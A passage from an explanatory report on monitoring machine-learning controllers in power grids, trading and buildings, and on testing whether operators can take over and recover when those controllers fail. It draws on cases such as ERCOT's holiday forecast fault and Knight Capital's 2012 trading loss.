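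In this example the standard deviation is 1,000 MW, and the forecast has started to run about 1,000 MW too low.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z*ₜ | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| *S*ₜ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

The alarm goes off on day 10. No single error was larger than two standard deviations, so an alarm set at three would not have gone off. The delay is typical, because each day the bias adds 1 to the sum and the allowance subtracts 0.5, and at a net gain of 0.5 a day the sum takes about ten days to reach 5.

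JMP, a statistical software maker, gives average waiting times for this test and for a Shewhart chart, a simple alarm that checks one observation at a time, normally against a limit of three standard deviations.

| Bias, in standard deviations | Simple alarm | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 observations | 465 observations |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
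| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

The CUSUM column is for a pair of sums, one that detects forecasts that are too low and one that detects forecasts that are too high. The pair gives a false alarm about every 465 observations, while a single sum, as in the formula, would give one about every 930. With one observation a day, the pair gives a false alarm about every 15 months, which most control room operators could tolerate. With hourly observations, it gives one about every 19 days. A building manager who ran the paired test once a day on each of 100 sensors could expect a false alarm about every five days.

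These averages assume that errors are independent and normally distributed, as *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) states for software that calculates them. Forecast errors are seldom independent, since a cold front that arrives early can cause errors several days in a row. If half of each day's error carries over to the next, the variance of a long-run average is (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times what it would be with independent errors. The sum then drifts above 5 more easily, so false alarms become much more frequent. Even for this simple kind of dependence, *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) had to estimate the waiting times by random simulation because the equations had no exact solution.

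*Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) sets the limit, *h*, with a block bootstrap, which joins random blocks of consecutive past observations into artificial histories and so keeps the dependence within each block. The procedure runs the test on these histories and adjusts *h* until false alarms are as rare as the user wants. A grid operator could do the same with a few years of residuals, although a higher *h* also delays detection.

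CUSUM is little use for monitoring trading returns. In a fund whose annual returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a loss of 2 points a year lowers the average daily return by about 0.013 daily standard deviations. CUSUM would take almost as long, on average, to detect a shift that small as to raise a false alarm.

### A fault that appears only at Christmas

This test would have caught ERCOT's double-counted holiday too late. The fault had no effect on working days, so it would have added nothing to the sum *S* between the release on 6 December and the holiday period. If the faulty forecasts were then three standard deviations too low, *S* would have been 2.5 after one day, 5.0 after two and 7.5 after three. Since 5.0 does not exceed the limit, the alarm would have come after the third day, when the holiday period was nearly over. A simple alarm might have gone off after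 the first day, but that is still too late for a forecast used to schedule power plants a day ahead.

Running the old and new versions on data from the previous Christmas and comparing their forecasts could have exposed the fault before release. In the earlier example, the forecasts match on a working day but differ by 4,000 MW on a holiday, which is large enough to notice without a statistical test.

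ERCOT already had most of what it needed to catch this failure. Billo (2022) told ERCOT's board in August, in *Load Forecasting Overview*, that ERCOT used backcasts, which run the forecasting model with actual instead of predicted weather. ERCOT's *2023 Load Forecast* (2023) adds that the day of the week and holidays are inputs to a backcast. Running a backcast with the new version for Christmas 2021, or for the Thanksgiving twelve days before the release, would probably have been enough.

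Suggesting a holiday test is partly hindsight, since a tester in November 2022 could have thought of hundreds of other conditions. But Billo's slides list holidays among the forecast's inputs, along with season, weather and recent demand. A rule to test every input at its unusual values would have included a holiday even if nobody suspected this fault.

Replays are limited by what was recorded. No earlier Christmas in PJM's training data was as cold as Christmas 2022. Engineers could combine a Christmas date with the weather of another cold week, but they would have no actual demand to compare with the resulting forecast. A test system can also differ from the live one. NERC's guide includes a September 2022 lesson about a flaw in antivirus software that froze control-room servers. Testing had missed the flaw because the test servers read and wrote far fewer files than the live ones.

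### Average error and the worst misses

Backcasts also help to separate errors in the weather forecast from errors in the model. If the forecast was 60,000 MW, the backcast 64,000 and actual demand 66,000, the weather forecast accounts for 4,000 MW of the error and the model for 2,000. But ERCOT publishes its backcast results as monthly averages, which can hide a large error on a single day.

Grid operators usually judge forecasts by the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the error as a percentage of actual demand. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for the Texas and federal regulators, told S&P Global that this was "wholly inappropriate" because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". ERCOT's wind forecasts for December 2022 support this view. ERCOT reports an average day-ahead error of 3.6% for the month and 5.07% for the four days of the storm. If every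 day counts equally, the other 27 days averaged about 3.4%, so the storm raised the monthly figure by only 0.2 points.

ERCOT had already moved away from judging wind forecasts by a single average. Its operations overview for January 2023 (ERCOT, 2023) describes a payment scheme that rewards its two forecast suppliers for accuracy in the hours that matter most for reliability: those when wind output falls by more than 2,000 MW, and those when demand has tended to rise while wind falls. A similar list for demand forecasts could include cold mornings and holidays.

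Two measures together are more useful than the worst miss alone: the average error with its sign, which reveals bias, and the number of hours in which the miss exceeded the available reserves. The worst miss depends on a single hour and can only grow as the record gets longer. A supplier could also avoid low forecasts by always forecasting high, which would leave the grid operator paying for idle plants. Comparing misses with reserves shows which ones are dangerous. With 5,000 MW in reserve, one 9,000 MW miss could cause an emergency, even though a month of 3,000 MW misses would only add expense.

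### Fingerprints of approved parameters

Two Sigma's live parameters no longer matched the approved ones, a mismatch that software can detect without any information about markets. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing one number in the file produces a different string. A program that compared the strings for the live and approved parameters every hour could have raised an alarm within an hour of the first unauthorised change, which instead went unnoticed for 21 months.

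This check works only if the people who build the models cannot edit the approved fingerprint. The fingerprint should also cover the settings around the model, such as limits, corrections and units, so that it would catch the forgotten minimum water temperature in the cooling example. Most false alarms will come from authorised changes that nobody registered. If these alarms occur every week, staff will learn to dismiss them.

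A matching fingerprint proves only that the file is the same. The model may still have drifted, or the approved version may have been bad from the start. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a related problem, in which AI agents that run for long periods can become less reliable even when their weights are frozen, because the memory they carry between sessions changes. A fingerprint of the weights would still match, so it would not detect the decline.

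When a controller is meant to change, it makes more sense to check that each parameter stays physically possible than to compare fingerprints. The Indiana heating controller normally updated its parameters every night, so its fingerprint would have been different every morning. Checking the parameters would have flagged the value that implied sunshine cooled the house.

### Comparison with a simpler controller

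Operators could detect a fall in savings like the one in the cooling example, from 10% to 2%, by returning the plant to its old rules one day a week and comparing the results with those from nearby days with similar weather.

If each comparison is uncertain by 8 percentage points, the fall in savings from 10% to 2% equals one standard deviation, and CUSUM needs about ten comparisons to detect it, or ten weeks at one comparison a week. Each day on the old rules gives up 100 kWh of savings, or $15 at 15 cents per kWh, while the fault wastes $84 a week. Alternating the controllers daily would shorten the wait to about three weeks but would permanently give up half the savings. The comparison would miss a fault that affects both controllers equally, such as a dirty cooling tower.

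For forecasts, the comparison takes very little extra work because both models can run at once. Billo's slides describe an hourly forecast for the next seven days, from five models ERCOT had developed and two from suppliers. The first forecast for 23 December would therefore have appeared around the 16th, and software could have compared the two groups from then on. Agreement among ERCOT's own five models would not have ruled out the double-counting fault if all five relied on the faulty software. The supplier models were less sophisticated, so ERCOT would have had to learn how much their forecasts normally differed from its own.

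### Who watches the monitor?

FirstEnergy's operators assumed the grid was fine because their alarm program was silent. A heartbeat prevents this mistake by sending a regular signal while the monitor is working, so a missing signal warns operators of a failure. NERC's reliability standard *IRO-018-1(i)* requires something similar of reliability coordinators, the organisations that oversee the grid across large regions. They must have a separate monitor that notifies system operators, not just support staff, when the alarm processor fails.

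A heartbeat that confirms only that a program is running can mislead. FirstEnergy's alarm program, for example, was still running after it froze. A safer method is to send a harmless test alarm through the whole system and check that it reaches the operator's screen. With a test every five minutes and a warning after two misses, FirstEnergy's operators would have known by about 14:25 that their alarms had stopped, 40 minutes before the first major line disconnected. The equivalent for a learned controller is a test input with a known correct response, such as a stopped sensor that should trigger the staleness check. The test has to run on separate equipment, or one failed server could stop both the monitor and the test.

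### How deployed models age

How often monitors need to check a model, and for what, depends on how models decline after release. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports an early systematic test of this decline, which combined four common types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. The researchers trained each model on one year of data, then compared its error at a random later date with its error at release. The models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations, although the researchers had chosen data without abrupt changes.

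That 91% is a share of combinations, not the chance that a model will fail in a given year. Eleven of the 32 datasets were share prices, which tend to rise over time, so some of the decline may have occurred because decision trees cannot predict values above those in their training data.

Some models declined gradually. One neural network predicted well for a year and then became much worse, while a regression on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error stayed fairly low but the errors became more spread out, so some predictions were far worse than the average suggested. A CUSUM of the residuals may miss this change because large positive and negative errors partly cancel, so a second CUSUM of the squared residuals would help. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* likewise argues that unstable reliability can matter as much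 as lower average reliability.

Vela and colleagues also found that drift in the data was a poor guide to when a model needed retraining, since some models still performed well on data that had clearly changed. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) supports this finding in district heating, which is closer to infrastructure control. It retrained its conventional models whenever a statistical test detected drift between 2021 and 2024. Retraining cut the error of one tree-based model from 30.03% to 19.31% and of another from 26.21% to 18.81%, but made two other types of model worse. Retraining did not consistently help more in years with more drift alarms.

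*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of forecasts for computer capacity, is more encouraging about drift alarms. It compared retraining after an alarm with retraining every month. The alarms led to about half as many retrainings, and the forecasts were more accurate for half of the data series. That is a good result if each retraining takes a lot of work to check, but an alarm still doesn't reliably indicate that a new model will be better.

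Leaving a model unchanged is not safe either. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) found a widening gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated every month. When a drift alarm goes off, it is sensible to train a candidate model and run it in shadow mode, where it receives live data but its output does not control the equipment. Engineers can then replace the old model only if the new one does better.

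Testing methods can also hide a model's ageing. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for studying changes in data, warns that a random split between training and test data mixes old and recent records and can make a model look more durable than it is. Test data should come from after the training period. *Drift Happens* (2026) also averages scores at each model age across models with many different training dates, so that one unusually difficult period does not look like ageing. An operator with ten years of demand data could plot the same curve of average score against model age and use it to decide how old a model may get.

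### Matching the cases to monitors

The warning times in the table are estimates, measured from the start of the fault unless stated otherwise. Confidence refers only to whether the monitor would have gone off, not whether it would have prevented the harm. For example, a warning about unfamiliar weather would not have kept PJM's power plants from freezing in Winter Storm Elliott.

| Case | Monitor | Likely warning | Confidence |
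|---|---|---|---|
| Half-counting loops in Oregon | Counts compared with neighbouring detectors | Hours to days | Medium; quiet roads give little data |
| Missing detector cards on US 421 | Nightly search for greens that run to their limit | Next morning | High; engineers found the fault this way |
| PJM's forecast for 23 December 2022 | Count of similar days in the training data | One or more days before the peak | Medium; depends on the definition of "similar" |
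| ERCOT's double-counted holiday | Replay of a past holiday | Before release, at least 17 days before the affected dates | High, if the test included a holiday |
| Lower demand in the 2020 lockdowns | CUSUM of daily residuals | About a week | Medium; the published figure is a fall in demand, not a forecast error |
| FirstEnergy's frozen alarms | Test alarm every five minutes | About 10 minutes | High |
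| State estimator with stopped measurements | Staleness check | 15 minutes to an hour | High; the company later added one |
| Invalid set points after a model update | Limits on each plant's set point | First invalid instruction | Medium; zero is a valid value for a plant that is switched off |
| Two Sigma's altered parameters | Hourly fingerprint check | Within an hour | High, if modelers could not edit the approved copy |
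| AXA Rosenberg's scaling error | Test portfolio with a risk worked out by hand | Before release | Medium; the test must include common-factor risk |
| Quantitative fund losses of August 2007 | None that clearly works | Days at best, from losses | Low; the cause lay in other funds' positions |
| Cooling networks that ignored their settings | Change one setting and check the prediction | Before release | High; the researchers found the fault this way |
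| Nest thermostats that lost power | Trend in battery charge after the update | Days, within the two weeks before the failures | Low; no public data on how fast batteries drained |

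## Testing whether operators can still take over

When a monitor raises an alarm, a person may have to take over from the automated controller. A forecaster might have to draw tomorrow's demand curve from a similar day last year, or a traffic engineer retime a junction by hand. People who write emergency plans tend to assume that staff can still do this work, but a company can test whether they can.

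### Four reasons a takeover can fail

Suppose a utility's machine-learning tool for forecasting demand fails, and the scheduler on duty makes a poor forecast by hand. The scheduler may have forecast well by hand five years ago but not done it since. This is operator skill loss, a decline in a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation. Alternatively, the scheduler may have joined after the company bought the tool and never learned to forecast without it.

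A skilled scheduler could also fail for lack of information. If the tool had already adjusted for a large factory shutting down overnight, for example, the scheduler might not know about the shutdown. Even an informed scheduler might not have enough time if the company has cut the desk from two people to one.

An incident report could call any of these "operator error", but the remedies differ. Operators whose skills have faded need practice, while new recruits need proper training. Better displays or a longer handover help someone who has lost track of the system, and an overloaded desk needs another person.

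### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of the problem, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people the hardest tasks and takes away the practice they need to do them. Designers automate whatever they can specify, so the operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. By then something has usually gone wrong with the process, and controlling it takes more skill than in normal operation.

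Operators who are out of practice can make a fault worse. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An operator who is out of practice may do the same, and then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own corrections.

Operators also forget knowledge they seldom use, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators were running many of the automated plants of 1983, and doubted that later generations would have the same skills. Operators hired after a control room adopted a learned forecast belong to that later generation.

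Even a skilled operator needs time to form a picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over an automated plant within a minute can't do that. Constant watching doesn't solve the problem, because people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

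Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to intervene in them. One remedy she suggested was for operators to take manual control for a short period in every shift, or to practice on a simulator where that is impractical.

Bainbridge wanted computers to use methods a person could follow, even if they were less efficient, whenever the person had to check the computer's decisions in detail. Learned controllers strengthen this part of the argument because a scheduler can't follow a neural network's calculation.

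*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, mostly of process plants and aircraft. It gives good reasons to expect operators' skills to fade, but does not estimate how fast or how far they would fade in a grid control room.

### How little the records measure skill

None of the incident records described so far includes a test of what staff could do before and after they started using a controller. The adaptive traffic survey recorded shortages of engineers and expertise, which could mean too few people, untrained people or both. FirstEnergy's operators lost track of the grid's condition in 2003, but they did not know their alarms had stopped, so the lapse is weak evidence of how skilled they were. The accounts from Two Sigma and the cooling trials do not measure anyone's ability to work without the models.

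Recent work on grid control rooms is mostly about what new tools could do. ERCOT argued in 2025 that machine-learning decision support lets operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. Even if it does so while the tool works, that doesn't show how operators would manage without it. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from a US national laboratory, calls for rigorous testing and human oversight, but none of the five contributions it lists is a measurement of operators' skill.

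In NERC's survey on machine learning, which received 47 responses, 47% of respondents disagreed that they would know when a tool was wrong, and 28% agreed that they would not know what to do if it failed (22 and 13 people, if everyone answered both questions). These answers are worrying because the industry expects people to act as a check on its software. But the survey measured only how confident people felt, and those who felt sure they could spot a bad forecast may never have had to.

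Choi and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres. If each ran two drills a year and shared the results, the industry would have about 280 direct observations a year, which would be far more informative than another survey. For now, the best evidence comes from laboratories, aviation and hospitals.

### Losing track in the laboratory

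In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that normally follows rules written by people. When the system failed, slower decisions were associated with poorer awareness of the situation. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness was poorer most likely because people had stopped working through the task and were passively following the program. The amount of control people kept made a major difference to their awareness.

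A laboratory task is presumably too short for a skill to fade much, so this is evidence about people losing track of what the system is doing. It suggests that a scheduler who reads and adjusts the learned forecast every day would take over more easily than one who only watches it go into the scheduling program. The length of the delay in the laboratory would not apply to a grid, because choosing a route is too different from balancing supply and demand.

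In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people do a simulated control task, with the work divided between person and computer in various ways. People recovered from a failure less well when they had no part in carrying out the actions. This gives a power company reason to be cautious about moving from a co-pilot, where an operator still enters each instruction, to active control. The evidence is modest because 30 people in a simulation are very different from a trained control-room crew.

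### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are a closer match, because they are professionals who supervise reliable automation for hours and must occasionally take over. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, and all said they had received considerable training in flying and navigating without automation.

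The 16 pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well, even though only two of them sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) switched off. During the arrival, they left their assigned course on only one of 48 occasions when flying this way. They held their speed less well, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two manual conditions during the climb after an abandoned landing.

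The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the flight computer that normally manages navigation, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one made none of the errors the researchers counted. Almost all the pilots could still operate the old radio navigation equipment. Their worst mistakes came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

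The researchers also simulated three instrument faults, after secretly switching off the system that normally warns of them.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Wrong heading | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| Wrong airspeed on every display | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

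The pilots would have scored almost perfectly on a drill that recorded only whether they noticed something odd. Seven of the 16 said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but those seven did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults.

Much of a grid operator's or forecaster's job is more like navigating than steering, so it probably relies on the more vulnerable skills. The study can't show how much the pilots' skills had declined, though, because nobody had given them the same test before they started using automation. Some may always have been poor at diagnosing faults, and three of the 16 did not report considerable early training in it.

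Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues take the result as a sign that pilots who habitually stop following the flight lose more skill, but a pilot who was tired that day would also have daydreamed more and made more mistakes.

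NERC has claimed that early autopilots raised the number of fatal crashes. A simulator study that counts errors does not support that claim. Supporting it would require crash rates per flight from before and after airlines adopted autopilots, and it is better not to repeat the claim until someone produces them.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, then used it on some dates but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the system's introduction, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre while the doctors got used to it.

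Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, which was not significantly different from the rate before its introduction.

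There was a clear change, but it may not have been in the doctors' skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382, and the patients were different as well. The analysis adjusted for age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so nobody can check whether they were more hurried. If they were, the equivalent in a control room would be a staffing problem rather than a loss of skill.

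Budzyń and colleagues dismiss the passage of time as the cause of the result, partly because experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that the doctors had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. A change in attention is more plausible, and the researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the remedy might be something other than retraining.

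*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no such decline. It followed a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Using the CUSUM test described under monitors, it found that the doctors who were better at detecting adenomas improved even in the rooms without AI, while the weaker ones stayed about the same. The Polish doctors also worked without AI on many days, so regular work without the tool may not be what preserved skills at this centre.

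The two studies don't settle whether AI makes doctors worse. For infrastructure companies, they are a useful warning that a drop in performance in a before-and-after comparison can reflect a busier season as easily as a loss of skill. Neither study covers people who learn the job with the tool, because one included only experienced doctors and the other left out examinations by novices.

### Does automation free attention?

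An experiment Bainbridge cites partly supports the argument that automating routine work frees people's attention for unusual problems. Pilots using an autopilot planned in more depth during emergencies in the aircraft itself, presumably because they did not also have to steer. But they planned in less depth when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft and the autopilot was handling them. In another study Bainbridge mentions, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's.

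Operators also don't always focus on the job when automation frees their attention. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a companion study to the one by Casner and colleagues, based on the same simulator sessions. In it, pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods, although the automation was meant to give them time to plan ahead.

The better evidence for the defence comes from the forecasters. ERCOT's staff caught the double-counted holiday, and one of PJM's two manual corrections during Winter Storm Elliott improved the forecast. They adjust forecasts as a normal part of their work, so they get practice and find out the next day whether they were right. Bainbridge says this is how people maintain their knowledge. A forecasting desk that stopped making corrections would lose that practice and feedback.

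Correcting a model's forecast by 2,000 MW is a smaller task than producing a forecast from scratch. Neither PJM nor ERCOT has published a test of how well its forecasters would do if every model were unavailable.

Some manual skills are not worth keeping. Nobody could work out the best schedule for a large grid by hand, and a person would be too slow to replace equipment that has to react within seconds. Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response to very fast failures, or not building the plant if a failure would be unacceptable. A company should therefore test the tasks its emergency plan assigns to people.

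### A drill for a forecasting desk

Suppose a utility with eight schedulers is about to introduce a learned demand forecast. If the tool fails, the scheduler on duty is supposed to start from demand on a similar day last year, correct for the weather and publish the result within an hour. The table gives a schedule for testing whether they can do this over the first year.

| When | Exercise | What to measure |
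|---|---|---|
| Month before the tool goes live | Each scheduler forecasts four past days by hand: two ordinary days, a holiday and a severe cold day | Minutes taken, error in MW |
| Every month | Each scheduler forecasts one real day before seeing the tool's forecast | Minutes taken, error once the meter data arrive |
| Once a quarter | A two-hour session on a training copy of the system, with unannounced faults | Minutes to notice, minutes to a usable forecast, its error, and whether the scheduler checked another source |
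| Months 6 and 12 | Each scheduler forecasts four new past days by hand | Change from that person's own baseline |
| Once a year | A full shift without the tool, with the usual number of staff | Tasks finished late or not at all |

At 40 minutes per manual forecast, each scheduler spends eight hours a year on each of three tasks: the three rounds of forecasts for past days, the monthly forecasts and the quarterly sessions. That is three working days per person per year, plus the full-shift drill.

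The monthly interval is a judgement. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots' cognitive skills deteriorated significantly after four months without flying, so a yearly exercise is probably too rare. Bainbridge's period of manual work in every shift would be safer but more expensive. During the monthly forecasts and the full-shift drill, a supervisor should have the tool's forecast available and end the exercise if the real grid has problems.

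During the quarterly sessions, schedulers will know that they are on the training system, but not which simulated mornings contain a fault or what the fault is. The faults should vary, because the pilots' usual training seemed to help them so little. One session could freeze the temperature feed at yesterday's value, and another could subtract a holiday twice or leave in an old 500 MW correction. Some sessions should also switch off the relevant alarm, as the researchers did with the pilots. An unfamiliar fault gives schedulers practice in working out what is wrong, although no drill can include a fault that nobody has thought of.

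Some mornings should have no fault. Otherwise a scheduler could get full marks by rejecting every forecast, and would learn to distrust a tool that is usually right. To avoid creating the same distrust, the faults should be introduced only in the training copy. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

### Reading the results

Each exercise tests for a different cause of poor performance. In the exercise using past days, schedulers have complete information and no interruptions, so a poor result suggests a lack of skill. The simulated faults also require them to notice a problem and find out what is happening, and the full shift adds the rest of their usual work.

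| Result | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|
| Good on past days at the baseline, worse later | The skill has faded |
| Poor on past days from the start | The scheduler never learned it |
| Good on past days, poor on simulated faults | The scheduler loses track of the system |
| Good on both, but work left undone in the full shift | Too few staff |

A small company can't learn much from pass rates. Testing eight schedulers on one fault each per quarter gives 32 results a year. If about three-quarters are passes, the rate would have to change by roughly 22 percentage points between years to exceed two standard errors. Comparing each person's times with their own baseline works much better, as in this invented example for the past-day exercise.

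| Scheduler | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, minutes | 35 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 50 | 38 | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Month 6, minutes | 37 | 55 | 38 | 65 | 47 | 50 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| Change | +2 | +15 | +8 | +20 | −3 | +12 | +18 | +8 | +10 |

The changes have a standard deviation of about 7.9 minutes, so the standard error of their average is 7.9/√8, or 2.8 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is about 3 to 17 minutes, which is clear evidence of a decline even with only eight people. The average is still well within the hour, but D now misses the deadline and G only just meets it. Either could be on duty when the tool fails, so the company should set a pass mark for each person rather than for the average, and decide beforehand what happens to anyone who falls short. Extra practice is a sensible response. If a poor result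 affects pay, colleagues have a reason to warn each other about the faults.

The slowdown could still have another cause, as in Poland. Perhaps the four new days were harder, or a new display confused everyone. Giving the two sets of days to half of the schedulers in one order and to the other half in the reverse order would keep harder days from being mistaken for a slowdown. Introducing the tool to four schedulers in January and the rest in July would help with other causes, because a decline in both groups by June could not come from using the tool, which the second group would not yet have. The drills also give schedulers practice, so the measured decline will tend to be smaller than it would be in a company that ran none.

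If a company has used its tool for years, it is too late to measure how well its schedulers worked before they had it. The company can still test whether each scheduler can publish a usable forecast within an hour without the tool, and it can test recruits before they first use it.

Other sectors need different tasks but can keep the same structure. A traffic engineer could retime a junction from recorded counts, one of which has been halved. A building manager could look for a stuck temperature sensor in an afternoon's data from the cooling plant. Both could repeat the exercise on new data six months later and compare their time and errors with their first attempt.

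## Switching to a fallback and bringing the system back

Even a scheduler who does well in every drill can do little if the faulty model keeps sending forecasts to the scheduling program. Recovery also depends on how quickly the company can stop the model's output, what replaces it, and how the company returns the repaired model to service.

### Six steps and a time limit

A recovery plan needs six steps, in this order.

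1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Stop the faulty output from reaching the equipment or the market.
3. Move to a known state, such as the last approved version, a fixed timetable or manual control.
4. Confirm that the fallback works by checking its effect, not just that it is running.
5. Find the cause.
6. Run the repaired controller in shadow mode, then return it to service in stages.

If engineers look for the cause before stopping the system, the fault continues to do damage in the meantime. They can save a copy of the live model, its settings and its inputs before restoring approved parameters in a case like Two Sigma's, so that the restoration does not destroy the evidence.

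Some systems need instructions at all times, so operators can't stop the output just by switching the controller off. A trading firm can usually stop sending orders, but a grid operator has to keep instructing power plants, so it might hold them at their last good set points for a few minutes.

The first three steps have to be fast enough:

detection time + decision time + switching time < time until serious harm.

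In New England, a bad demand forecast published at 09:30 does little harm before 17:00, when the operator commits extra plants for the next day. If staff take two hours to notice the error, half an hour to decide what to do and an hour to forecast by hand, they finish with four hours to spare. A faulty controller in the five-minute dispatch loop could send 42 sets of instructions in those three and a half hours.

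### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, kept trading after it had filled the orders. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case is included for comparison because the faulty part was ordinary code, not machine learning.

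Knight had just updated the router for a new stock exchange programme. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted the shares already traded, but did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. In July 2012 a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg.

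Knight had installed the new code in stages from 27 July, which is normally a sensible precaution. But the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so the fault probably could not have appeared before then.

From 08:01, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 09:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to act before any harm occurred, but it had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up. They had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it, so the technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

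In one attempted repair, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the seven servers began to make the same mistake as the eighth. The SEC does not give the time of the removal, so it is impossible to work out how much it added to the loss.

Rolling back to the previous version is often a good way to reach a known state. It was part of the recovery at the grid company whose model update sent invalid set points to power plants. At Knight, though, the old version was safe only with the old inputs, so staff would have had to block the flagged orders before removing the new code, or disconnect the router.

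Knight's fault was so fast that it needed an automatic stop. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion short, adding an average of about $2.5 million in new positions every second. If staff had taken two minutes to notice the fault, three to decide what to do and one to disconnect, Knight would still have lost about $60 million at the average rate of loss. This figure is rough because the loss also depended on later prices.

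The positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, which the router would have passed in about a second at the average rate. Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. An automatic stop at $2 million might also have caused false alarms, because the account held positions from other sources. Comparing the orders that entered the router with those that left it would have been less prone to false alarms, since nearly 19,000 trades per customer order would be abnormal on any day. The SEC found that Knight lacked this control.

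### A five-second pause in May 2010

An automatic stop acted within seconds during the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. US share and futures prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as fast. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, regulators traced the crash to a fund's automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts. These contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion.

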